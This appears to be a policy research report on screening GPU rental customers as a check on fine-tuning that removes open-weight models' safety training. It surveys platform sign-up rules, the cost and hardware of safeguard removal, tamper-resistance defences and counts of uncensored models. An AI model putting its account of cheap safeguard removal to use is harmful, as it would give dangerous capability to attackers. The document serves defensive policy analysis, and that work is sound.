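# Customer Screening at GPU Rental Marketplaces as a Check on Harmful Fine-Tuning

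## How GPU rental works and what customers are asked today

A GPU rental marketplace is a website that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, by the hour or less. Many of the machines belong to other people, from data-centre firms to hobbyists with a gaming card at home. The owner of a machine is the host, and the person who pays to run jobs on it is the renter. Rentals are priced by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU used for one hour. Customer screening on these sites means finding out who renters are, and perhaps what they intend, before they get a machine or while they use it. Screening might help limit the misuse this report covers, which is retraining a freely available AI model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

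An AI language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer has adjusted through training. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or an app. Others publish the file, and the model is then called open-weight. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to recall it.

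Before release, developers usually give a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for help with, say, a weapon or a fraud. The effects of this training are stored in the model's weights, the file that holds everything it has learned, so anyone who has the file can alter them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Nearly all fine-tuning is innocent. A hospital might adapt a model to its own style of notes, or a games studio might adapt one to the speech of its characters. Runpod, an American rental platform, advertises fine-tuning as one of its standard uses, alongside ready-made open-source models. Safeguard removal means deliberately changing the weights, by fine-tuning or by direct editing, so that the model no longer refuses. People often publish the resulting uncensored models for others to use. Removing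 safeguards takes little computing, and from the outside the job looks much like the hospital's.

### One rental, from sign-up to deletion

Signing up works much the same way across marketplaces. A renter registers with an email address, clicks a link to confirm it and pays in advance, often with a minimum of five or ten dollars. By then the platform has the details the renter typed and the data the browser sent. Runpod's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists names, billing addresses, phone numbers, employers, the IP address (which identifies an internet connection) and a log of the pages a visitor viewed. A renter who signs in through Google or GitHub also shares the username and profile picture from that account. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) has a similar list, and Vast.ai, a marketplace based in California, reserves the right to compare accounts to find people using several names. These policies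 describe what a company may collect, which can be much more than any one renter has to supply, and typing a name into a form doesn't prove who the renter is.

At Runpod, card details go directly to payment processors such as Stripe, while the platform keeps the order numbers and transaction history. The processor learns which card was charged and how much, and the bank that issued the card knows whose account it is, but neither learns what the customer will use the machine for. A platform that relies on cards is in effect depending on the bank's knowledge of the customer, which the platform does not see.

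The renter then picks a machine by chip, memory, price and location, and chooses a template, which is a ready-made software set-up. Renters may learn little about who supplies the machine. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' review of GPU clouds, criticizes Vast.ai for generally showing a machine's location but not who runs it.

The job runs in a container, a walled-off software environment that keeps one customer's files away from another's. The host can tell that somebody has rented the machine, and earns money for the hours it is used. Renters partly have to trust the host not to find out more. Runpod (2026) forbids hosts to inspect renters' data or analyse their usage patterns, and removes those who do. Vast.ai argues in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that hosts have little incentive to pry, because they would risk a reputation that took time to build. Both reassurances suggest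 that prying is possible. They also make it harder to design a screening scheme, because the host is physically closest to the job but may have promised its customers not to look.

According to Runpod's *Billing overview*, the company charges by the second, runs billing every five minutes and stops a customer's machines when the balance reaches zero. Accounts start with a spending limit of $80 an hour across all resources, meant to protect customers from runaway bills. The limit rises automatically as an account builds up a history, but a customer who wants a higher one immediately has to write to the support team and describe the use. This is the only place in Runpod's billing rules where a customer has to explain a purpose, and the requirement depends on the size of the order, so the rules don't require an explanation for a small job.

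Vast.ai states that it destroys the data on an instance, its term for a rented machine, as soon as the client deletes the instance. Account records last longer. Vast.ai keeps some personal information after an account closes, to prevent fraud and help with investigations, and it keeps a history of the changes a user made to their details. Runpod retains personal information for legal, accounting and fraud-prevention purposes without committing to a fixed period. Where European data-protection law applies, Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* lets a customer demand, within 30 days of the contract's end, that the company delete personal data it processed on the customer's behalf, and gives the company 90 days to comply. An investigator a year later might find names, payments, dates and internet addresses, but the files that would show what the job was are likely to be gone, and the renter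 will have taken the retrained model.

### What each type of supplier asks

Marketplaces are one of several places to rent a GPU, and suppliers differ in who owns the hardware and how the customer pays.

The large clouds and their general-purpose competitors own or lease data centres and sell many services besides GPUs. At sign-up, they check customers mainly through payment details. DigitalOcean says in *Payment Methods* that it uses payment information to verify identity because of spammers and bots. They ask for more as an account grows. DigitalOcean limits the number of GPU machines, among other things, and its *How to View Resource Limits for Teams* sets out five tiers, with prepayments ranging from nothing to $4,000. On Paperspace, its GPU service, DigitalOcean asks customers who want a higher limit how they are using the machines and how many they need, and it may separately ask them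 to verify the account. Vultr (2025) asks customers who want a higher limit to select the size of their organisation, describe their use cases and type their name as a signature. In terms supplied for a British government procurement catalogue, the French provider OVHcloud (2024) reserved the right to request supporting documents and to refuse or deactivate an account whose details were incomplete, inaccurate or fraudulent. Those terms do not show how often it requests documents.

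Some specialist GPU clouds, which sell little except computing power, go further. Latitude.sh restricts new accounts until the customer adds a credit card, on which it places a temporary $5 hold, and then either uploads a government-issued identity document through Stripe's identity service or buys $100 of credit. The company says its aim is a secure platform free of abuse, and either option may well serve that aim, since a spammer who opens hundreds of accounts cannot afford $100 for each. If the concern is one person running one job, however, the credit purchase is a poor substitute for the document, because it doesn't provide a verified name. GPUhub (2025) requires real-name authentication before renters can open a service on their machine to the internet, but not before they train privately on the same machine.

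NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, runs a matching service for organisations under its *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*. Every user needs a business email address. NVIDIA hides buyer and supplier from each other until the supplier accepts a request, so that matches depend on technical specifications rather than relationships. The supplier thus agrees in principle before knowing who the customer is, though it can still look into the customer before signing a contract. This arrangement is fair for competition, but it would be hard to reconcile with a rule that suppliers must screen customers before accepting requests.

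Like the rental traced above, most peer-to-peer marketplaces ask for an email address, a prepaid balance and a card. Some add a check for customers who pay in other ways. Runpod tells customers to complete any required identity verification before their first payment in cryptocurrency, which makes sense because without a card the marketplace can't rely on a bank's identity check. At least one small marketplace asks everybody for more. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) require both hosts and renters to confirm an email address and a phone number, upload a government identity document and pass a liveness check, which tests that a real person is in front of the camera. It is unclear whether a marketplace can require all this and still attract customers, because nothing indicates how much business MicroDC does.

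Networks paid in cryptocurrency spread the work over machines operated by many separate people, and organise the market with a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Dispersed (2026), part of the Render Network, describes itself as a decentralised platform giving clients access to GPUs around the world. Akash has a programme that lets people offer a high-end gaming card at home. Sign-up can require little information. One network's *FAQ* lists an email address, a password and a confirmation link, followed by a deposit in cryptocurrency. Practice varies, and some networks also take payment cards. It is also unclear who would check customers, since a network of this kind may have no central company that handles every transaction.

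### What the terms forbid

Suppliers of every type publish long lists of banned uses. TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024), from another marketplace, bans sexual exploitation of minors, fraud, incitement to violence, malware, phishing and much else, including misrepresenting or concealing one's identity. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* policy, from a specialist cloud, bans unlawful use, money laundering, malicious software and anything that may endanger minors or any other person. GPUhub bars renters from using its internet-facing service to generate pornographic, violent or other illegal content with AI. *Prohibited Content Categories in Service* (2026), from ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms, quotes a version of Runpod's terms that bans content involving illegal drugs, alcohol, gambling and pornography. Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* also covers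 AI agents that customers run on its services.

None of the clauses just listed from TensorDock, Fluidstack, GPUhub or Runpod mentions altering an AI model's safeguards. The closest is probably Fluidstack's ban on attempts to circumvent "any security controls or mechanisms". A lawyer might stretch that to cover a model's refusals, but the clause sits among prohibitions on password cracking and penetration testing, so Fluidstack almost certainly meant computer systems. On a plain reading, then, a renter who removes a model's refusals breaks no specific rule until somebody does something harmful with the result. Some of these platforms do restrict other specific kinds of job. TensorDock and Fluidstack ban cryptocurrency mining without written consent, and GPUhub bans it outright on its internet-facing service. Platforms could add safeguard removal to their lists with almost no effort, though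 they would have to exempt researchers who remove safeguards in order to study the practice.

Enforcement is discretionary. TensorDock reserves the right to investigate violations but expressly declines any obligation to do so. Akamai's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) allows the company to end a service after repeated violations or a single material one, and to consider what the customer has done to prevent abuse. Marketplaces also tend to present themselves as intermediaries, which gives them a further reason not to intervene. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Runpod calls itself "only the venue" connecting hosts with consumers.

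### Hosts face stricter checks than renters

Marketplaces with rules for both sides generally require more proof from hosts, who supply the machines, than from renters. Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, which let individuals contribute hardware and is now closed to newcomers, requires identity verification from every host. The company's billing rules mention identity verification for renters only in connection with cryptocurrency. According to TensorDock's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated page, renters deposit money by card, while hosts in the United States must give Stripe a social security number. Vast.ai's strictest requirements also apply to hosts. To earn the trust label described in Vast.ai's *Become a Certified Data Center*, a host needs at least five servers in a professional facility, a registered business that owns the equipment, and owners who have passed identity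 verification. According to Vast.ai's *For Neoclouds*, a page aimed at smaller cloud companies, fewer than 10% of hosts are certified. The word "verified" on a marketplace listing can also mislead, because the label may mean only that a machine has passed automated reliability tests.

Platforms vet hosts more than renters partly because they pay hosts and collect from renters. TensorDock tells hosts that Stripe checks their identity to make sure the payment is legal, and that the number they provide goes on a tax form if they earn over $600 a year. Renters also want to know that their data is safe, so platforms can use host vetting as a selling point. Platforms have had no comparable reason to vet renters apart from payment fraud and spam, and requiring a working card prevents much of both. MicroDC is the exception because it makes the same demands of hosts and renters.

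The present checks apply to hosts, but screening for harmful fine-tuning would need to cover renters, because they are the ones who would retrain the model. Platforms that verify hosts already have a procedure, and usually a supplier, that they could extend to renters on a larger scale. The cost per customer would matter more, though, because a renter may spend only ten dollars, while a host may stay for years.

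### The parts of a know-your-customer check

Most proposals for customer screening are modelled on banking. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes customer due diligence as gathering information about who is using a service and for what purpose, in order to reduce financial crime. People often use the term interchangeably with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and platforms sometimes write "KYC" when they mean a photograph of a passport. It is better to treat these checks as six separate tasks, because a platform can do one and skip the rest.

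The first two are identification and verification. Identification means the customer states a name, an address and other details. Verification means checking those details against an independent source, such as a government document. Most of the renter sign-ups described above require only identification, with a payment card as partial verification.

When the customer is a company, a third task is to establish its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. A business email address does not identify that person, because anyone who registers a company can have one. Vast.ai has described compiling documents on its data-centre partners' ownership structure, source of funds and identity, but its sign-up process includes no such check for renters.

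List screening compares the customer's name with official lists, chiefly of people and firms under sanctions. A cheaper check is to ask the customer. The clause of Runpod's terms reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* has each user declare that they are not on such a list, not in an embargoed country and not acting for anyone who is. A false declaration gives Runpod grounds to close the account. The declaration will not stop someone who is willing to lie, and hardly anyone who might retrain a model for harm will be on a sanctions list anyway.

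After opening an account, a bank must keep monitoring transactions for behaviour that does not fit the customer, which requires some earlier idea of what to expect. BlueDot Impact's example of such behaviour in the cloud is a developer who uses far more computing than the stated project needs. GPU platforms do little monitoring of this kind, at least by their own account. GPUhub monitors content that renters expose to the internet. Runpod does not actively monitor workloads on its Secure Cloud, which runs in vetted data centres, and presents this to customers as an advantage.

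Finally, a bank that suspects a transaction involves crime must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. TensorDock and GPUhub reserve the right to tell the police about suspected illegal activity, but they can choose not to. BlueDot Impact notes that no due-diligence scheme of this kind yet exists for AI, although there are proposals to create legal duties.

### How screening could deter

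There are three ways customer screening might discourage someone from using rented GPUs to remove a model's safeguards. They rely on different parts of the screening and fail for different reasons.

The most direct way for a platform to prevent misuse is to refuse the customer. To do that, it needs evidence that the renter is dangerous, such as a match on a list, a false document, an implausible account of the project or a previous ban. A first-time offender with a clean record and a real passport supplies none of these. Bans also depend on recognising people who come back. Runpod prohibits anyone whose account it has closed from opening another, according to ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination*, but where the platform knows a customer only by an email address, the rule depends largely on the banned person's willingness to obey it.

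Screening can also deter misuse without turning anybody away. Uploading a document, waiting for approval, answering questions and paying a larger deposit all take time or money, and some people will give up. Those who are only curious are more likely to do so than those who are determined. Honest renters face the same requirements, and for a student with a ten-dollar project, the burden could easily outweigh the value of the rental.

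The third effect comes from making the customer traceable. The platform may let everyone in, and the deterrent is the renter's knowledge that a checked name is on file and that investigators could obtain it. The privacy policies of Runpod and Vast.ai both allow disclosure to the authorities. Traceability can deter the first-time offender whom refusal misses, provided that the person fears being caught. Tracing the renter also requires somebody to discover the harm, connect it to a particular model, and connect that model to a particular rental before the records disappear. The name on file must then belong to whoever rented the machine. A renter who gave only an email address and a card number has left a lead that can be followed through a bank, but one who paid in cryptocurrency may not have left even that.

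## Measuring the computing needed to remove safety training

Screening is easiest when a platform is looking for an unusual job. It could question every customer who wants a hundred GPUs for a month and bother almost nobody else. If removing a model's safeguards takes one GPU for an hour, the platform would have to question nearly all its customers. For most open-weight models, removing the safeguards takes much closer to one GPU for an hour. The very largest models are an exception, mainly because they need more memory, not because the work takes long.

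### How the cost fell

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. *BadLlama* (2023) described removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200. In a later paper in the series, *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) spent under $0.50 to do this to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model took five minutes on a single GPU and the larger one took 45 minutes. Methods that were new at the time cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. The smaller job also ran on a free cloud service in half an hour.

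Volkov estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The drop came from better algorithms, and the cost is unlikely to rise again because many of them were general improvements in fine-tuning that honest users also wanted. Volkov expected the cost to fall by a further factor of two to ten in 2025, but this hardly mattered for screening, since cutting a job's cost from fifty cents to five doesn't make it harder to spot.

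These early figures are better evidence of how often the models refused than of how useful their answers were. Volkov counted how often the altered model attempted an answer, and pointed out that a model could score well on that measure while producing gibberish. Scores on exam-style tests barely fell, so the models probably still worked, but Volkov postponed a proper comparison of answer quality until a later version of the paper.

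### Recent measurements of time and money

In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed the safeguards from models of 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, each in two ways, and recorded between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours per job on NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre chip. Larger models took longer. They list between 0.38 and 1.08 GPU-hours on older chips for five earlier studies by other groups. Their own jobs took longer than Volkov's on models of similar size, probably because they retrained all the weights and Volkov retrained a small fraction.

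Someone who wants a model that never refuses could also start from a base model, which has learned from a great deal of raw text but which its developer has not yet taught to follow instructions or to refuse any. Teaching it to follow instructions takes much more computing than removing safety training. Feng and colleagues list three published examples, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, that took 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times as much as their most compute-intensive removal.

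Volkov's 45-minute run cost under $2.50, which implies a price of at most about $3.30 per GPU-hour. At $3.30, the removals by Feng and colleagues would have cost between $3.30 and about $6, and training from a base model between roughly $1,700 and $8,500. An H200 may well rent for more than the chip Volkov used, but even at double the price the longest removal would cost about $12. A marketplace's usual minimum deposit would therefore cover most or all of the job. A platform that flagged customers by how much they spent would flag those training from a base model, most of whom are presumably researchers and start-ups, and miss those removing safety training.

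These prices cover one successful run, and an attacker may need several. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard test of how well models withstand tampering, tried 40 variants of each attack on each model and kept the most damaging. Forty runs of 1.83 GPU-hours would take about 73 GPU-hours and cost around $240 at the same hourly price. An attacker developing a method from scratch might pay that much, but the published price for a single run is about right for someone repeating a method that already works on the same model. That price also excludes the attacker's time and the effort of finding training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether obtaining the examples is a real obstacle.

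Safety training might be harder to remove from newer models, since their developers know about these attacks. In November 2026, Young (2026) tested this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, each pair an earlier and a later release from the same family. Young edited the models directly instead of fine-tuning them, and counted removal as harder for whichever model in a pair still refused more of 972 harmful requests after the same number of editing attempts.

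Across the pairs, the later release's refusal rate after editing with the established methods ranged from 1 percentage point below its predecessor's to 37 points above. With a recent alternative, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Much of this variation may be chance. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair, the refusal rate typically moved by about 9 points. Only one of the increases in the main comparison, in the OLMo family, was clearly too large for such run-to-run variation to explain.

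Young's results also overstate how well the models resist editing. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models, still refused 14.0% of the harmful requests after the study's best edit, but a copy that someone else had edited and published refused only 1.4%. For the later OLMo model, the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%. Young did not measure the hours or dollars needed, but each model in the main comparison ran on one GPU. A screener therefore has no reason to expect newer models of this size to require noticeably larger rentals.

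### How a model's size changes the job

Memory determines whether a person needs to rent GPUs to remove a model's safety training, although most of the price depends on how long the removal takes. To work at a reasonable speed, a GPU has to hold the model's weights in its own memory, and a model too big for one GPU has to be spread over several. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Parameters are commonly stored at sixteen bits each, and compressing them to eight or four bits saves memory but loses some accuracy.

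Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026). At four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes (GB). An H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes ten of them. Data-centre GPUs usually come eight to a machine, and eight H200s have only 1,128 GB, so the renter needs at least two machines that can work together. The table gives the same calculation, which counts only the weights, for some smaller models, including GLM-5.2, another large Chinese model.

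| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 141 GB GPUs needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 203 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 10 |

Training needs more memory than this, because the GPUs must also store information about how each weight is changing. Volkov cites more than 780 GB for fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model in the most straightforward way, which is 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, Kimi K3 would need about 34,000 GB, or about 240 GPUs. Methods that alter only a small part of the model need far less, and direct editing involves no training. In practice, a model of this size therefore requires between 10 and 240 GPUs, and probably closer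 to 10.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They had a machine with eight H100s, an earlier data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, for a total of 640 GB. Few private individuals own such a machine. Their software could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on it, but not the 405-billion-parameter Llama, whose weights fill 810 GB at 16 bits. To get round the memory limit, they had to write separate code for a copy of that model compressed to eight bits.

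Dombrowski and colleagues also give a reason to care more about the large models. They measured two things: the share of dangerous questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks that a model was willing to answer, and its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge. Multiplying the two gives their estimate of what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

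Llama 3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests on the biology questions when their safeguards were intact, and with up to 95% when the safeguards were removed. Accuracy rose from around 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The product of compliance and accuracy therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, regardless of size, but rose with size for the models without safeguards.

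The estimate is crude. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knew no biology but complied with every request would still score about 0.25 by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues also caution that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, in which case the estimate is too high. Still, it is hard to doubt that a model that knows more can reveal more once it stops refusing.

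The screener's problem depends on the size of the model. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 GB of memory, which is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits or a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Russinovich notes that direct editing takes minutes on consumer hardware. For models of this size, even careful screening at the rental platform reaches only people who have no suitable card, and they may find that somebody has already published an uncensored copy.

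For the largest models, nearly everyone outside a company or a university would have to rent GPUs, so the platform has some real leverage. The number of GPUs rented together would reveal the job, but the bill might not stand out. Two eight-GPU machines stay within Runpod's starting limit of $80 an hour at any price up to $5 per GPU-hour. To notice such jobs, a platform would have to set its limit by memory instead of dollars, which would also flag every customer who rents a large machine to run a large model for ordinary purposes.

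Large models give the platform more chances to screen a customer, because they still need a lot of memory after their safeguards are removed. The stripped Kimi K3 needs about ten GPUs each time it runs, so a person who plans to use it for weeks will probably be renting for weeks. Someone who strips a small model on their own gaming card can keep using it at home.

Small models are also becoming more capable, which helps attackers. Volkov cites three models that score about the same on a widely used test of general knowledge: the 65-billion-parameter Llama from early 2023, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 from spring 2024. The size needed for that score fell by a factor of 17 in little more than a year. One test is limited evidence of a trend, but if anything like this trend continues, models with abilities that now require a rented cluster will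 later fit on a home graphics card, and screening will only have delayed access to them.

### Can developers make removal more expensive?

Removal would be easier to notice if developers could build models that resisted it. But a defence would have to multiply the computing needed several hundred times to turn a two-GPU-hour job into one the size of the base-model training runs that Feng and colleagues list.

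Most defences modify the safety training so that later fine-tuning cannot easily undo it. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama 3 with such defences. The researchers scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. All 21 models, including the five with defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Some defences did better against particular attacks, but an attacker can use a different one.

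Researchers often measure how well safety training resists removal by counting the training steps it withstands, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. Developers of defences frequently report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The gap between developers' and outsiders' results is a good reason to wait for independent tests before relying on any new defence.

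That caution applies to the defence Feng and colleagues propose. It protects against fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards instead of example answers. In their tests it cut the harmfulness of the attacked models by 52.4% on average, compared with 2.7% and 10.1% for two earlier defences. It also withstood several attacks adapted to it. But it targets one family of attacks, and they suggest combining it with other defences to protect against ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

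Filtering the pretraining data has worked better. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns most of what it knows from a huge body of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from that text and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood.

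Ten thousand steps sounds like a large job, but it is easy to work out what it would cost to rent. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 in ordinary use performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ such operations a second, so it would finish in about 31,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours. At $3.30 an hour, that costs less than $30. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take about 90 GPU-hours and cost about $300. Both jobs fall far below legal thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues tested only up to 10,000 steps, so fully teaching the model what it had missed could cost more, but nothing yet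 shows that it would cost enough for a rental platform to notice.

An attacker can still quickly and cheaply make a model willing to answer, but if a subject was filtered out of its training data, the model can provide little information about it. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information well when it was supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. An additional defence helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

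Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works for whole fields of science or engineering but does not durably instil simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It is unsettled whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A fraudster who wants persuasive messages needs nothing a developer could sensibly filter out. Even in biology, results depend on how the developer filters the data, and Casper and colleagues cite one ineffective attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

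Russinovich instead lets the attacker remove the model's refusals. The released model behaves normally and refuses harmful requests. After the attack, it answers them fluently but gets critical details wrong, and nothing marks which answers are faulty. Seven of the eight models with this defence met the targets Russinovich set in advance. In those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a flaw serious enough to make the procedure fail, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack.

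This defence does not increase the computing needed for the removal, so the job is as inconspicuous as before. Instead, the attacker has more work to do afterwards, either checking the answers or asking many times and comparing. How much work depends on the model. By combining 64 answers to each request, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on one model and 62.5% on another. The defence does not claim to stop an attacker who has a reliable independent source of the correct details. It is also useless if an undefended copy of the same model is already public, so it cannot protect models that people have already downloaded. Filtering cannot protect those models either, because a developer has to do it before training begins.

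## Finding the routes that avoid rental platforms

Someone without a rented GPU has at least four ways to get a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. They can download a model that someone else has altered, alter one on a home computer, pay for a website that runs an altered model, or manipulate an unaltered model into answering. Screening at rental platforms does not affect people who use these methods, so its value depends on how well the methods work.

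### Downloading an uncensored copy

Most published uncensored models are on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. The most recent large count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched the site for 55 telltale terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It found 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, and used GPT-5 to sort them into categories. About 30% were false matches. The rest included 3,471 originals, which are models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed redistributions, which are smaller copies packaged to run on ordinary computers. All of them dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The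 count also leaves out private models and other model-sharing sites.

At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Originals have an average of 2.4 such copies each, often under other people's accounts or on other sites, so taking down the original doesn't remove the model. One of the three big repackagers, which had 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but 10a Labs says other copies of those models still circulate.

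Producers published about 89 originals a month until October 2025, when an automated tool appeared, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Removing safeguards already took very little computing, so the tool mainly reduced the expertise needed. This suggests that a lack of skill had been holding people back more than a lack of GPUs, which is discouraging for any scheme that restricts GPUs. The tool explains only part of the increase, though. It accounted for 54% of originals in early 2026, and if that share held for the whole period, other methods still produced about 155 a month.

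10a Labs did not record what hardware the producers used. But 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which a gaming card can handle, so many producers probably did not need to rent GPUs.

### Why another study counted 11,598

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, reported 11,598 such models on Hugging Face. That is more than three times the 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs study, even though Lin and colleagues finished collecting data eight months earlier. The main reason is that they counted every compressed copy as a model. Without the 8,647 compressed copies, their total is 2,951, somewhat below 10a Labs' count.

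The two studies also define an uncensored model differently. 10a Labs looked for deliberate removal of safeguards, while Lin and colleagues included any model without them, even a base model never trained to refuse. Lin and colleagues also went back to 2022 and used a different method. They started with models and datasets whose status they knew, mapped which others derived from them, and trained a program to infer the status of the rest. The program was correct about 99% of the time on models with a known status.

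Because their definition is broader, their download figures are a poor measure of demand for models with the safeguards removed. The ten most popular models on their list account for nearly half of the downloads. The top one, with almost 20 million, is a general-purpose base model from 2023 that has plenty of innocent uses. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives a better idea of demand because its search was mainly for names and tags that advertise the removal of safeguards. By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. A single ordinary model with 7 billion parameters had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Download counts also overstate the number of users, since a person who runs a model on a fresh machine each time has to download it again.

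### Why one copy serves everyone

Safeguards have to be removed from a model only once, because anyone can download the altered model after it is published. If a rental platform turns away nine out of ten people who want to strip a model and publish it, the tenth publishes it and the other nine can download it. Screening is more effective at a gun shop, where each dangerous buyer turned away is kept from getting a gun, at least for the moment.

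Suppose that *n* people independently try to publish an uncensored copy of the same model, and that screening stops each of them with probability *p*. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − *p*ⁿ

If screening stops 90% of attempts and 20 people try, the chance that a copy appears is 88%. Screening that stopped 99% would reduce that to 18%, but it would help this much only while few people are trying. If all 1,055 producers tried, about ten would still get through. They won't all want the same model, and their attempts aren't fully independent, because a requirement that stops one person may stop others for the same reason. But people who use their own hardware face no screening, and a small model can be fine-tuned that way, so screening rentals can't prevent a copy of one from appearing.

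Recording names would also do little to deter most of these producers. They publish openly, often under accounts they have kept for years, and some regard their work as a public service. The developer of one automated removal tool told NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that this is stifling. Someone with that view would probably tell a rental platform honestly what the job is for. Any harm comes later, from a stranger who downloads the result and has never dealt with the platform.

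### Altering and running a model at home

Memory limits the size of model a person can use at home, as it does on a rented machine. The table estimates the largest models that fit on three kinds of hardware, with a quarter of the memory left free for everything besides the model's weights. It assumes four bits per parameter for running a model and sixteen for modifying one, though methods that work on compressed weights would allow larger models.

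| Home hardware | Memory | Largest model it can run (4 bits) | Largest model it can edit (16 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end gaming card | 24 GB | 36 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Top gaming card | 32 GB | 48 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Desktop computer with shared memory | 128 GB | 192 billion parameters | 48 billion parameters |

The last row refers to machines whose main processor and graphics chip use the same memory, as Apple's recent computers do. They are slower than a data-centre GPU, but that hardly matters when only one person is asking the model questions.

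Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, puts the limit for the 32 GB card slightly lower, at about 40 billion parameters. It estimates that with one such card, costing under $2,500, anyone can run models that match the best ones available 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the practical gap may be somewhat longer. The head of an AI security company told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to remove a model's safeguards, but this is presumably true only of quite small models.

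Few people would spend $2,500 on a graphics card to avoid showing a passport for a ten-dollar rental. But many already own a suitable card for gaming, and screening rental customers does not deter those among them who plan harmful fine-tuning.

### Hosted services and manipulated models

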